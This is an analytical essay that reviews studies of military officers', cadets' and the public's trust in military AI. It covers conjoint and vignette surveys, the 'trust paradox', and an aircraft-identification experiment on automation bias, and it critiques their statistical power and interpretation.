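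The effect of civilian deaths may also have little to do with AI. Lushenko did not include a version of the scenario with human crews or analysts, and officers would presumably also give a lower rating to a conventional bomber that killed a thousand civilians. The ratings may not even measure trust. He defines trust in terms of expecting a technology to perform reliably, and a weapon can be both very destructive and predictable. Some officers may have used the scale to express disapproval of the result.

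The results for precision fit the definition of trust better. Officers' average trust rose with how well the system was said to work, as calibrated trust should, from 0.59 at moderate precision to 0.62 at substantial precision and 0.70 at maximum precision. The experiment had no correct rating to compare these with, so it is unknown whether trust rose by the right amount. In a US Army War College podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Henschke makes a related distinction between whether people trust something and whether it deserves their trust.

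Average trust was about 0.65 regardless of the platform or which country had adopted the technology. Lushenko had expected officers to trust ground-based systems more, because he thought ground combat was more vivid to decision-makers, and to trust systems more if US adversaries also used them. A few officers mentioned China in their comments, and one reasoned that if China had the same technology, it might also have developed countermeasures. The experiment could have missed small effects. Each of the six countries appeared in only about 140 ratings, so a difference between two countries would have needed to be around 0.06 to be distinguishable from chance.

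### Full autonomy in strikes

Officers were especially wary of systems that carried out strikes with full autonomy. Lushenko reports an effect on trust of −0.12 for this combination, compared with −0.09 for full autonomy overall. The effect was about +0.10 or +0.11 when mixed-initiative systems did non-lethal work.

The −0.12 could be the total effect of full autonomy on trust in a strike system, or an extra reduction on top of the one that officers applied to autonomy in other uses. If the four purposes that Lushenko names were the only ones and appeared equally often, the first reading implies that full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12 in strikes and about 0.08 elsewhere. The second implies reductions of about 0.18 in strikes and 0.06 elsewhere. The first seems more likely, because the positive figures for non-lethal work make sense as comparisons with a mixed-initiative strike system, and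 the −0.12 would then have the same baseline. If so, officers objected more strongly to autonomy in lethal uses, but most of the objection also applied to non-lethal ones.

This also shows how an average effect depends on the mix of systems in the experiment. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the political science articles they reviewed gave every profile equal weight, including unrealistic ones. They reanalysed an experiment on elections to the US Congress in which a candidate's gender seemed to make no difference when all profiles had equal weight. When they weighted the candidates to resemble real members of Congress, Republican women were at a disadvantage and Democratic women were at an advantage.

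Lushenko also gave every level equal weight, which he acknowledges produced some odd combinations, such as a communication relay that causes civilian casualties. He argues in defense that military planners also face uncertainty and missing information. The −0.09 estimate still doesn't predict how officers would respond to the systems their forces actually buy, though his approach may make the exercise feel more realistic. The penalty should be larger for a force that used autonomy only for strikes and smaller for one that used it only for intelligence collection.

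### Mild trust, with a few fragile results

On average, officers leaned slightly towards trusting AI, although Lushenko concludes that they remain sceptical. The average score across platforms and countries was about 0.65, equivalent to 3.6 on the original scale, where 3 is the midpoint. Even fully autonomous systems scored 0.59, or about 3.4. Bad features mostly reduced officers' trust without turning it into distrust.

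A score above the midpoint has limited meaning, however, because it depends partly on which systems the survey included. More systems with terrible results would have lowered the averages. Officers may also support a technology they distrust, so an officer who gave a system a low score might still field it. In the podcast, Lushenko says that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because military leaders present AI as necessary for keeping an advantage over adversaries.

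Officers evidently preferred regulation to none, but average trust did not differ significantly between international rules (0.67) and US rules (0.66). The sample was too small to rule out a modest preference for either. Lushenko emphasizes international regulation, and one officer wrote that international oversight was important for ensuring compliance with international law, but the experiment gives no reason to think that officers want international rules most.

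Some of the other findings are weak because Lushenko counts a result as significant if *p* is below 0.10, meaning that a result at least that large would turn up by chance less than one time in ten if the feature had no effect. Many researchers use the stricter threshold of 0.05. The experiment compared roughly two dozen feature levels with their baselines, so about two would be expected to pass the looser test even if none had any effect. This objection applies to the +0.05 for protection, but not to the effects of civilian deaths, maximum precision and full autonomy, which all have *p* below 0.001.

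Also at the looser threshold, officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI gave ratings 0.14 higher. This difference looks larger than the effect of precision, but it rests on much less evidence. Each officer rated systems at several levels of precision but held only one view about Congress, so the comparison is between fewer than a hundred people. It is also only a correlation, because Lushenko didn't vary congressional approval in the scenarios. Officers who are comfortable with AI might be more comfortable with Congress approving it.

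The same caution applies to results that fell short of significance. Saving 20–22 soldiers instead of 0–2 raised trust by 0.04, which was not significant, and Lushenko infers that officers expect to lose at least that many soldiers in a war. Yet he counts high mission contribution as having an effect when it raised trust by only 0.05, or 0.04 with controls. The gap between the two results is too small to show that officers regard about 20 deaths as normal. They may have valued those lives, and the sample may have been too small to show it.

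### Battlefield technology or advice to a commander?

The most serious problem is that the article's subject doesn't match what officers rated. Lushenko writes throughout about AI for "strategic-level decision-making", and his article appeared in a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. In their introduction to the issue, *Computer says, "war"?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) focus on how AI might influence a state's decision on whether and when to fight, either through automated defences that start a conflict or through software that gives leaders predictions and recommendations. They contrast this with tactical decisions about selecting and attacking targets.

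In Lushenko's scenario, the war has already begun. The officers read about a technology on a ground, air or space platform that Army forces use for purposes such as strikes or relaying messages. Nobody in the scenario receives a recommendation or decides whether to accept one, and an officer could have pictured an armed drone while answering without misunderstanding the question.

Lushenko originally described the survey as a study of trust in human-machine teams. His January 2024 article for the Modern War Institute discussed officers' trust in partnering with machines on the battlefield. ANU's *Battlefield Trust for Human-Machine Teaming* (2024), the announcement for a seminar he gave at the Australian National University that June, describes the survey as a test of what shapes trust in teams of people and AI-enhanced technologies. By June 2025 he was presenting it at a British conference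 as a study of strategic-level decision-making. The officers had answered the survey in October 2023, so only the interpretation of their answers could have changed.

Lushenko defends the broader interpretation by noting that war college students learn to connect tactical operations to campaign plans and to strategic aims such as deterring an enemy or ending a war. He argues that they plausibly judge AI by a common set of factors at each level, which would make their attitudes "scalable".

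Extending results about strike drones to intelligence software is partly reasonable. An officer who wants a drone to be accurate probably wants intelligence software to be accurate too, and if regulation matters for one, it probably matters at least somewhat for the other. But some features have no clear equivalent in a headquarters. No one can state in advance how precise software is at assessing whether an adversary is bluffing, because there are few past cases to test it on. The software also doesn't directly kill civilians or save soldiers, since its effects depend on what leaders do with the assessment.

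Lushenko also cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. He takes this as a sign that they think carefully about a technology's design and use. That may be true, but people who draw this distinction might also trust the two to different degrees, so the survey's results may not simply carry over from one to the other. He recognizes that other scholars may disagree about whether the results scale, and suggests that they repeat the survey with scenarios explicitly about strategic decisions, such as how to deter an enemy or end a war. He has also compared levels of command in separate scenarios, which bear on the question more directly.

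The most relevant result for decision support may be that, of the three levels of autonomy, officers trusted mixed-initiative systems most on average. A decision-support system leaves the final choice to an officer, so it resembles these systems more than it resembles a fully autonomous weapon. Officers trusted fully autonomous systems less, but those systems fall outside the definition of decision support.

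### Is the penalty for autonomy a matter of principle?

Officers may have trusted fully autonomous systems less out of principled resistance, and the experiment's design gives some support to this explanation. Officers were told how precise each system was, how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved and how much it helped the mission. On average, these results were the same for fully autonomous and mixed-initiative systems. An officer who cared only about results would have had no reason to prefer either, yet trust was 0.09 lower for the fully autonomous systems.

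As with the Australian cadets, though, officers may have wanted a human in control because they thought it was safer. A system can do well in one war and then fail when the enemy changes tactics, and a human supervisor might notice the failure and stop it. The survey can't distinguish this concern from a belief that only people should make such decisions.

A better test would be whether the penalty for autonomy persists when the system is extremely accurate. It should persist if officers object to autonomy on principle, and shrink if they are worried about errors. The −0.09 is an average over all three levels of precision, so the penalty could be the same at each level, or large for imprecise systems and almost absent for precise ones. The article reports how autonomy combined with purpose, but not how it combined with precision.

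The averages suggest that officers were willing to trade human control for precision. If the effects simply add up, moving from a mixed-initiative system of moderate precision to a fully autonomous one of maximum precision would lower trust by 0.09 for the loss of human control and raise it by 0.11 for the added precision, a net gain of 0.02. That is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to trust autonomous machines however accurate they are. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than mixed-initiative ones, which suggests that they did not value human control above everything.

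Officers' written comments are more divided. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which is close to principled resistance. But the same officer also accepted that AI is a big part of the future. Another insisted that human interaction was vital and that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". That objection covers only the final decision and leaves room for AI to advise the person who makes it.

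In a third comment, an officer demanded a high degree of certainty before a strike. The officer raised a concern of principle about strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", but asked for precision above 95%. If better accuracy would satisfy the officer, accountability can't be the whole objection.

These comments show that some officers hold each view, but neither the comments nor the average ratings show how common the views are. The same average penalty could result if every officer marked fully autonomous systems down by about a third of a step, which would suggest a mild general preference for human control. It could also result if about 13% of officers, or roughly a dozen people, gave every such system the lowest possible rating while the rest didn't care about autonomy, which would suggest a small group of principled objectors. Each officer rated about three fully autonomous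 systems, so counting the officers who gave all of them the lowest rating would help to distinguish the two patterns.

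## Senior officers and cadets compared: command level, oversight and rank

The scenario in the conjoint experiment didn't specify whether the AI was informing battlefield decisions or decisions about the war as a whole. Lushenko varied this in a separate experiment at the same two war colleges, also in October 2023, and reported the results in *AI and the future of warfare* (Lushenko, 2023), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, then studied cadets to see whether junior personnel trust AI more than their seniors do.

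### One scenario per officer

Lushenko assigned each officer at random to one of five groups. Four groups read about AI that served either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline group, read a scenario that left these details unspecified. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5. Lushenko has a name for each of the four combinations:

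| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | "Centaur" warfare: people control machines on the battlefield | "Minotaur" warfare: machines control people in combat, from foot patrols to warships |
| **Strategic decisions** | "Mosaic" warfare: algorithms help to plan strategy while people supervise | "Singleton" or "AI-general" warfare: a machine has wide latitude to direct the war |

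Mosaic warfare is the closest to AI decision support. The software forecasts what the enemy might do, finds a workable strategy and helps arrange logistics, while people keep overall supervision. Centaur warfare can also include advice, such as a list of targets for a field commander. In the minotaur and singleton scenarios the machine is in charge, so ratings of them are weak evidence of how much officers trust advice that a person can reject.

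"Machine oversight" could also mean different things to different officers. Lushenko describes it both as machines controlling humans and as "killer robots" that choose targets with little or no human supervision. Some of the Finnish officers were willing to let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. If American officers make the same distinction, their ratings of minotaur warfare depend on whether they pictured machines controlling people or autonomous weapons choosing targets.

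An officer who reads only one scenario can't easily guess what the researcher is comparing, which makes it harder to give the expected answer. But each officer gives only one trust rating, compared with nine in the conjoint experiment, so the design needs many more people. Lushenko's article doesn't include the number of participants. The "nearly one hundred" responses he reported for the Modern War Institute came from the conjoint survey.

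### Least trust in a machine strategist

Officers' trust was lowest for singleton warfare, at 18.8% below the baseline group, and was 10.5% below baseline for mosaic warfare. Lushenko doesn't explain whether these are percentages of the baseline average or points on a rescaled measure. If they are percentages of the average, and the baseline group averaged 3 out of 5, trust was about 0.6 points lower for singleton warfare and 0.3 points lower for mosaic warfare.

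Both scenarios concern strategic decisions, so the gap between them suggests that human oversight made officers less distrustful of a machine strategist. However, Lushenko reports tests of each group against the baseline, not against each other. The decline for mosaic warfare was statistically significant when he compared group averages, but not when he estimated the average change in the probability of trust.

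Lushenko also concludes that officers distrust AI less when it aids decisions "at higher echelons" under human oversight. The two percentages can't support the claim about echelons because both are for the strategic level. To isolate the effect of level, he would have to compare mosaic warfare with centaur warfare, which has the same human oversight but serves tactical decisions.

The baseline also complicates the comparison. Officers who read about an unspecified technology could imagine any use of AI, and people may view AI in general more favourably than any particular use of it. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the American public that Lushenko helped to conduct, found this pattern. Its control group read only that advances in AI had led to new technologies. Trust and support were lower in each of the groups that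 read about AI in armed drones, driverless cars or social media moderation. Some of the decline among officers could likewise come from specifying the technology.

The low trust in singleton warfare may reflect an expectation that the machine would perform badly more than principled resistance. Officers who object to machines deciding whom to kill should object most to machines on the battlefield, but trust was lowest when a machine set strategy. Lushenko quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's idea that combat could be modelled as a game won by destroying more enemies while preserving more friendly forces. Strategy has no comparable score for an algorithm to maximize, so an officer with calibrated trust might well trust a machine less with strategy than with combat.

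Trust was also higher among officers who thought the United States had a moral obligation to use such technology abroad, and among those who thought other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to follow. But in the conjoint experiment, telling officers which other country had the technology made no clear difference to their trust. The two results are compatible, because an officer can believe in an AI arms race without finding a particular system more reliable when China has it too.

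Officers with more education trusted AI less. Lushenko suggests that knowledge raises doubts about what AI can do in war. But Kreps and colleagues found that members of the public with more education trusted AI slightly more. Nearly all officers at a war college have university degrees, so the military study is probably comparing people with different amounts of advanced study.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

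Support for singleton warfare was 18.3% below the baseline, almost the same decline as for trust. But support for minotaur warfare was about 6.5% above the baseline, the highest of the four types, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. This is hard to reconcile with Lushenko's statement that officers "consistently prefer human control of AI", because minotaur warfare puts the machine in control.

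Lushenko thinks officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, which senior leaders regard as the key to defeating a well-armed enemy. He also suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace a form of warfare they dislike. The experiment provides no direct evidence that they do, because officers who felt pressured and officers who expected a military advantage could have given the same ratings. Lushenko asks whether officers might support giving AI control of nuclear weapons at the tactical level, though he says the question needs far more testing. The scenarios varied only the level of decision and the type of oversight, so they are a poor guide to attitudes about nuclear weapons.

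Kreps and colleagues use the term "trust paradox" for this pattern, in which people are more willing to support or use a technology than to trust it. They surveyed 1,008 American adults in October 2022, using quotas for age, gender, race and location. Respondents read descriptions of AI used for cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. The AI's autonomy, precision and regulation also varied at random. After each description, respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they supported the use of AI in that setting and how much they trusted it.

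Support slightly exceeded trust in every area. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.059 for police surveillance, 0.054 for drones, 0.050 for cars, 0.047 for surgery and 0.045 for social media. Each gap is about a fifth of a step on the original scale.

For the reference case, a car under full human control with AI that was right 85% of the time, support averaged about 3.3 and trust about 3.1, both slightly above the midpoint. These results therefore don't mean that Americans typically support technology they distrust. To find out how common the paradox is among individuals, researchers would need to count those who rated support above the midpoint and trust below it.

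The gap between support and trust was also steady, at 0.049 to 0.052 for all three levels of autonomy, although people clearly trusted full autonomy less. Perhaps people answer questions about support slightly more favorably than questions about trust, whatever the technology. That explanation works less well for the officers, who all answered the same two questions but showed the gap mostly for minotaur warfare.

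Kreps and colleagues tested five possible reasons for the paradox:

- fear of missing out if others use the technology;
- a belief that its benefits outweigh its risks;
- a belief that it does the job more efficiently than people;
- optimism that future safeguards will make it more trustworthy;
- transparency about how it works.

Kreps and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether a description of AI changed each belief, and whether people who held the belief also gave higher ratings. All the beliefs except transparency appeared to influence the ratings. But this analysis focused on AI that replaces human judgement in social media moderation, and the results were nearly the same for trust as for support. A belief that raises both by the same amount can't explain the gap between them. They also say that the second experiment does not directly study the paradox.

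Supporting a technology without trusting it may not be much of a paradox. An engineer clearing a minefield might not trust a detector that misses one mine in ten, but she would still want it if her present one misses three. Support depends on the alternatives, while trust in Lushenko's sense does not. Kreps and colleagues define trust differently, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable based on a judgement of similar intentions or values, so the paradox may not be the same for officers and the public. In ANU's *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2026), Lushenko attributes the paradox to the benefits people see in AI, and says support depends on how and why armed forces use a technology.

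Officers' support for adopting an AI tool doesn't predict their reliance on it any better than their stated trust does. An officer might recommend buying targeting software because it is fast, then check every target by hand, which would lose most of the time saved.

### Do cadets trust AI more than colonels?

Many people expect younger personnel to trust AI more because they grew up with computers. Lushenko relied on this assumption in a 2023 article when he argued that experienced officers were probably more inclined to distrust AI than junior ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) tested the assumption on cadets.

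On a podcast with his colleagues and Adam Henschke, Lushenko says that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions, which implies that they trusted minotaur warfare less to begin with. He adds that cadets could be "digital immigrants" as much as digital natives. Lushenko later cited the cadet study as further evidence that service members don't endorse handing decisions entirely to machines, and that their trust depends on whether AI use complies with the law.

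Cadets don't seem to trust AI indiscriminately, but finding out whether they trust it more than colonels do would require both groups to rate the same scenarios. The two studies share a typology of command level and oversight, but they may not have used the same scenarios. Lushenko's 2023 article only summarizes what the officers read. If the cadets' version of minotaur warfare had a computer ordering soldiers on patrol and the officers' version had a drone picking targets, a difference in trust could come from the scenarios alone. The gap between the cadets' and officers' scores therefore can't be treated as an effect of rank.

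In the public survey, Kreps and colleagues found that trust was 0.008 of a step lower for each additional year of age. As a rough estimate, a 20-year-old might therefore rate AI about 0.2 of a step higher than a 45-year-old, or 0.05 on a 0–1 scale. Men were about 0.21 of a step more trusting than women, so a sample of cadets and a sample of colonels could also differ slightly in trust if they had different proportions of women.

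Officers may not follow the same pattern as civilians. Lushenko's 2026 article cites research in which users start with high trust in AI and lose some of it as the system makes errors. That would make veterans more sceptical than novices. But he also cites evidence that people born between 1997 and 2007, the generation of most of today's cadets, are sceptical of AI too.

Sparrow also says in the podcast that people who grow up with a technology may learn that the old fears about it were silly, or may become so used to it that they no longer notice fears that were justified. So even a well-measured difference between cadets and colonels wouldn't show whose trust was better calibrated. The difference would still matter to the people who buy these systems because, as Sparrow says, senior commanders can't assume that younger users will feel and behave as they do.

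### Rank and service within the war colleges

All the officers in Lushenko's conjoint survey rated systems drawn from the same set, which avoids the problem of different scenarios. Lushenko reports that trust varied by rank only "to a limited degree", and takes this as a sign that senior officers have absorbed a strong professional culture.

A simpler explanation is that the officers were too similar in age and seniority for rank to make much difference. Small differences between majors and colonels don't show that cadets and colonels think alike. Lushenko acknowledges that he didn't explore generational differences and calls for more research on both rank and generation.

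The survey also included an Army school and a Navy school, but the main text of his article reports no comparison between them. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret. Both schools also teach officers from other services, so a student's school doesn't always match her service. The scenario was about US Army forces, so naval officers were judging another service's equipment. If they had trusted it less, the reason might have been unfamiliarity with ground warfare rather than a naval attitude to AI.

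That leaves the Australian cadets as the main survey evidence on services. In Galliott and Wyatt's survey, the share flatly unwilling to deploy with a robot that decided for itself how to use force was about 6 percentage points higher in the army than in the navy. If the sample was 800, the army group had about 360 cadets and the navy group about 176, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 1 to 12 percentage points. The difference is probably real, but it could be trivial or quite large, and it is one of several comparisons the survey allows. Researchers may learn more about how services differ from the records of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's Aegis warships, whose crews had to act on automated advice.

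### Rank, age and the officers who stay

Even if a good survey found that cadets trusted AI more than colonels did, the difference could have several causes besides rank, because a 20-year-old cadet and a 45-year-old colonel differ in many other ways that might affect trust.

Age and generation are the hardest to separate. A 20-year-old cadet in 2023 was born in 2003 and a 45-year-old colonel in 1978, so the cadet is both younger and from a later generation. If people become more cautious with age, the cadet will think like today's colonels when she reaches 45, but she will keep her trust in AI if it comes from growing up with computers. A single survey can't distinguish these possibilities. Following the same cadets for decades would help, although AI will also change in that time, and trust may change with it.

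Experience and responsibility could each lower trust. Many of the war college officers had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones, so they may have seen military technology fail. A colonel is also more likely than a cadet to be held responsible for a wrongful strike. Researchers could better estimate the effect of rank by comparing officers of the same age but different ranks, such as a major who joined late and a lieutenant colonel who joined at 22. They could isolate the effect of experience by comparing officers of the same rank who have and haven't worked with automated systems.

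Differences in trust between cadets and senior officers may also reflect who stays in the force. Most cadets never attend a war college, and those who do may have held different views from the start. Suppose half of a class of cadets are enthusiasts who rate their trust at 0.70 and half are sceptics who rate it at 0.50, for an average of 0.60. If enthusiasts are half as likely to reach a war college, perhaps because technology companies hire them away, the average among those who do will be about 0.57, even though nobody's trust has changed.

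Kahn and colleagues matched West Point cadets with civilians of similar age and education, so age is unlikely to explain any difference between the groups. But the cadets had both chosen a military career and received military training, and the comparison can't separate these influences. Surveying cadets on their first day and again before graduation would help separate them, provided the survey also tracked civilian students over the same years.

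### How large a gap must be before a small survey finds it

Small samples add to these difficulties because they can hide real differences. As an illustration, suppose that 50 cadets and 50 colonels rate the same system on a trust scale from 0 to 1. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, which measures how widely they spread around each group's average. These figures don't come from any of the studies above. The standard error, or typical chance error in the gap between the two averages, is:

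0.25 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.05

At the usual 5% threshold, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 × 0.05, or about 0.10, to be statistically significant. A true gap of 0.10 would produce a significant result only about half the time, because chance makes the observed gap smaller than the true one as often as larger. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must be about (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.05 = 0.14, which is 0.56 points on a five-point scale.

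The table shows the smallest gap that a survey would detect 80% of the time with groups of different sizes, under the same illustrative assumptions.

| People in each group | Smallest reliably detected gap (0–1) | Steps on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If being 25 years older lowers officers' trust by 0.05, as the civilian estimate implies, a survey with 50 people per group would detect the difference only about one time in six. Any significant result would also exaggerate the difference, because an observed gap must be at least about 0.10, twice the true size, to reach significance. Even a rank difference of 0.09, as large as the penalty for full autonomy in the conjoint experiment, would be missed more than half the time. Ratings in the public survey had a standard deviation somewhat above the 0.25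 assumed here, which would raise the smallest gap that groups of 50 could reliably detect to about 0.16.

Uneven groups make differences harder to detect. If 85 out of 100 officers were majors or above and 15 were more junior, a survey would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.20 or more. This is another reason not to read much into a finding of "limited" variation by rank. The nine ratings per officer in a conjoint experiment help a little by averaging out some of the noise in each person's answers. If half of the variation in ratings is between officers, the detectable gap with 50 per group falls from 0.14 to about 0.10. Asking each officer about more systems would barely reduce it further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having so few officers.

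By the same arithmetic, if the vignette experiment had about a hundred officers, with 20 in each group, it could reliably detect only differences between groups of about 0.22 or more, which is nearly a full step. It could easily have missed a modest preference for centaur over mosaic warfare, or the reverse.

Researchers need even more people to learn whether rank changes how officers respond to a feature, for example whether human oversight reassures colonels more than cadets. They would have to measure the effect of oversight at each rank and compare the two effects, each with its own chance error. For the same precision, this requires four times as many people as comparing cadets with colonels. With 50 people in each of the four groups, the study could reliably detect a difference between the two effects only if it were about 0.20 or larger.

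## The aircraft identification experiment with West Point cadets

The war college officers rated imaginary systems and never had to act on a recommendation. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American political scientists, tested reliance with an aircraft identification task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports how about 9,000 adults in nine countries did the task in 2022. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task three years later, which allows a rare comparison between future officers and civilians.

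### The task

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, based on the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They began with five practice rounds, which had clear images, no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In the five easier rounds they could still see enough to work out the answer. The other five were harder, and sometimes one of the three features was completely hidden.

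After each answer, a "team member" usually offered its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right or wrong, which made eight versions. In a ninth version, the control, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

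The adviser was therefore right only about half the time, even when the survey described it as extensively tested. Nothing in the description indicated this, and a participant who believed the description had good reason to expect the adviser to be right much more often.

Members of the public averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, or 53%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Following a well-tested adviser is sensible for someone who is guessing, so a willingness to change answers isn't necessarily a bias.

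The main outcome was how often people switched, or changed their answer after receiving advice. The public switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right half the time contradicts a participant's first answer in only half of the rounds, however skilled the participant is. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched in about 46% of disagreements.

### A little knowledge of AI

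Horowitz and Kahn expected to find a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it, in how people rely on AI. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot have learned its limits.

To test this, the researchers scored each participant's background in AI. The score combined their answers to two quiz questions, their familiarity with AI through news, acquaintances, study or work, and their experience with programming and AI applications. The table shows how the estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice varied with each part of the score, with other characteristics held at their averages.

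| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with some background in AI switched more often than people with none. But these figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they show greater reliance but not whether it was excessive. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence on that point from participants who scored below 60% during practice. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the switches prompted by an algorithm corrected a mistake, and the rest introduced one. The share that corrected a mistake rose to nearly 70% among those with the most background.

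The fall in switching at the top of the scale is less certain than the rise. If *x* is the combined background score, Horowitz and Kahn's model changes the log-odds of switching by 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*², so predicted switching peaks at *x* = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The 16% in the table appears to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in their summary table, the model predicts about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no background. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both quiz questions fully correctly.

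The experiment also did not randomly assign participants' background in AI. People who know more about AI may be more careful on tests or better at judging shapes, and Horowitz and Kahn could adjust only for the differences they had measured.

Other research casts doubt on whether knowledge of AI reliably reduces overconfidence. RealKM's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) summarizes a paper in Computers in Human Behavior in which higher AI literacy was associated with overestimating one's own competence. This finding concerns self-assessment, and people who overrate themselves might follow a machine less. Still, it suggests that people can learn about AI without getting better at judging when to use it.

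### The cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to cadets recruited from an international relations course that West Point requires all cadets to take, so the sample wasn't confined to those with an interest in technology. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

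Cadets and the public reported almost the same overall trust in AI, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their answers to individual questions differed much more. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed. Cadets were keener on AI in some ways. Their net agreement that AI is exciting was 79.5 points, compared with 61.6 among the public. But the public tended to agree that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans (+26.6), while cadets tended to disagree (−6.9). Cadets were also more likely to call AI dangerous and much less likely to call it sinister.

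The table compares how they performed.

| | Cadets | Young, university-educated public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice, all rounds | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| "Algorithm aversion", easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. The higher figures in the last row come from a second comparison by Kahn and colleagues, which used only easier rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.4–12.1% for cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public.

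These results depend on only 20 errors by cadets. In the model, a cadet's estimated odds of following wrong advice were about 39% of a civilian's, with an uncertainty range of about 19% to 81%. The gap is probably real, but it could be much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

Kahn and colleagues found almost no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets and the public. They took this as evidence against their prediction that cadets would be less averse. They also concluded that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Neither conclusion is reliable, because of what the 44% and 45% figures appear to measure.

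### What counted as aversion

A test of reliance requires rounds in which the AI contradicts the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues say they selected such rounds, but their results include about twice as many as that selection would produce.

Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions involved an AI. So the 236 cadets should have had about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the 702 members of the public about 1,560. The AI should have contradicted the first answer in half of those rounds.

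| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expected easier rounds with AI advice | 524 | 1,560 |
| Expected rounds in which that advice contradicted the first answer | 262 | 780 |
| Rounds used to calculate the percentages | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 143 |
| "Aversion" | 229 | 718 |

The numbers used, 516 and 1,592, are close to the totals for all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. This is an inference from the counts, as Kahn and colleagues don't say it.

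The adjusted results support this reading. If the AI was wrong in half of the rounds, the cadets made 20 errors in 258 of their 516 rounds, or 7.8%, and the public made 143 in 796, or 18.0%. These rates are close to the adjusted estimates of 8.3% and 18.2%, which cover only easier rounds with wrong advice. The counts could instead include only disagreements but combine the easier and harder rounds, which would also come to about 524 and 1,560. But the adjusted estimate would then imply that the public made about 142 of the 143 errors in the easier rounds, leaving almost none for the harder rounds, where people had less information.

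The inference matters because Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to match it. Under that definition, a participant who answers "enemy", gets the same correct answer from the AI and keeps it has not followed the advice, so the round would count as algorithm aversion even though the two agreed. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never switched would be recorded as averse every time the AI was right.

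This would explain why "aversion" looks so common. If the AI was right in half of the rounds, the 229 cadet cases make up about 89% of the rounds with correct advice, and the public's 718 cases make up about 90%. Many participants had probably already given the right answer, since people are unlikely to have rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations.

If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets would already have been right in about 199 of the 258 rounds in which the AI was right. That would leave 59 rounds in which the AI could have corrected them, and they refused the correction in 30 of those, or about half. By the same rough calculation, the public refused about 304 of 382 corrections, or 80%. Cadets could therefore have been much less averse to AI than the public, as Kahn and colleagues originally predicted, even though the published percentages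 are almost the same.

These estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. The real rounds had a time limit and partly hidden aircraft, which may have made the cadets' first answers less accurate. If only 60% of those answers were right, the cadets' refusal rate would be about 72%. A few more or fewer rounds with correct advice would also change the cadet figure considerably. Kahn and colleagues could determine the rate directly by counting only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right.

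The figures for wrong advice have a similar problem, but it doesn't weaken the main finding. Wrong advice can mislead participants only if their first answer was right. Cadets were right more often in practice, so they probably had more chances to be misled, yet they made fewer of these errors. Counting errors per chance would probably widen the gap between the groups.

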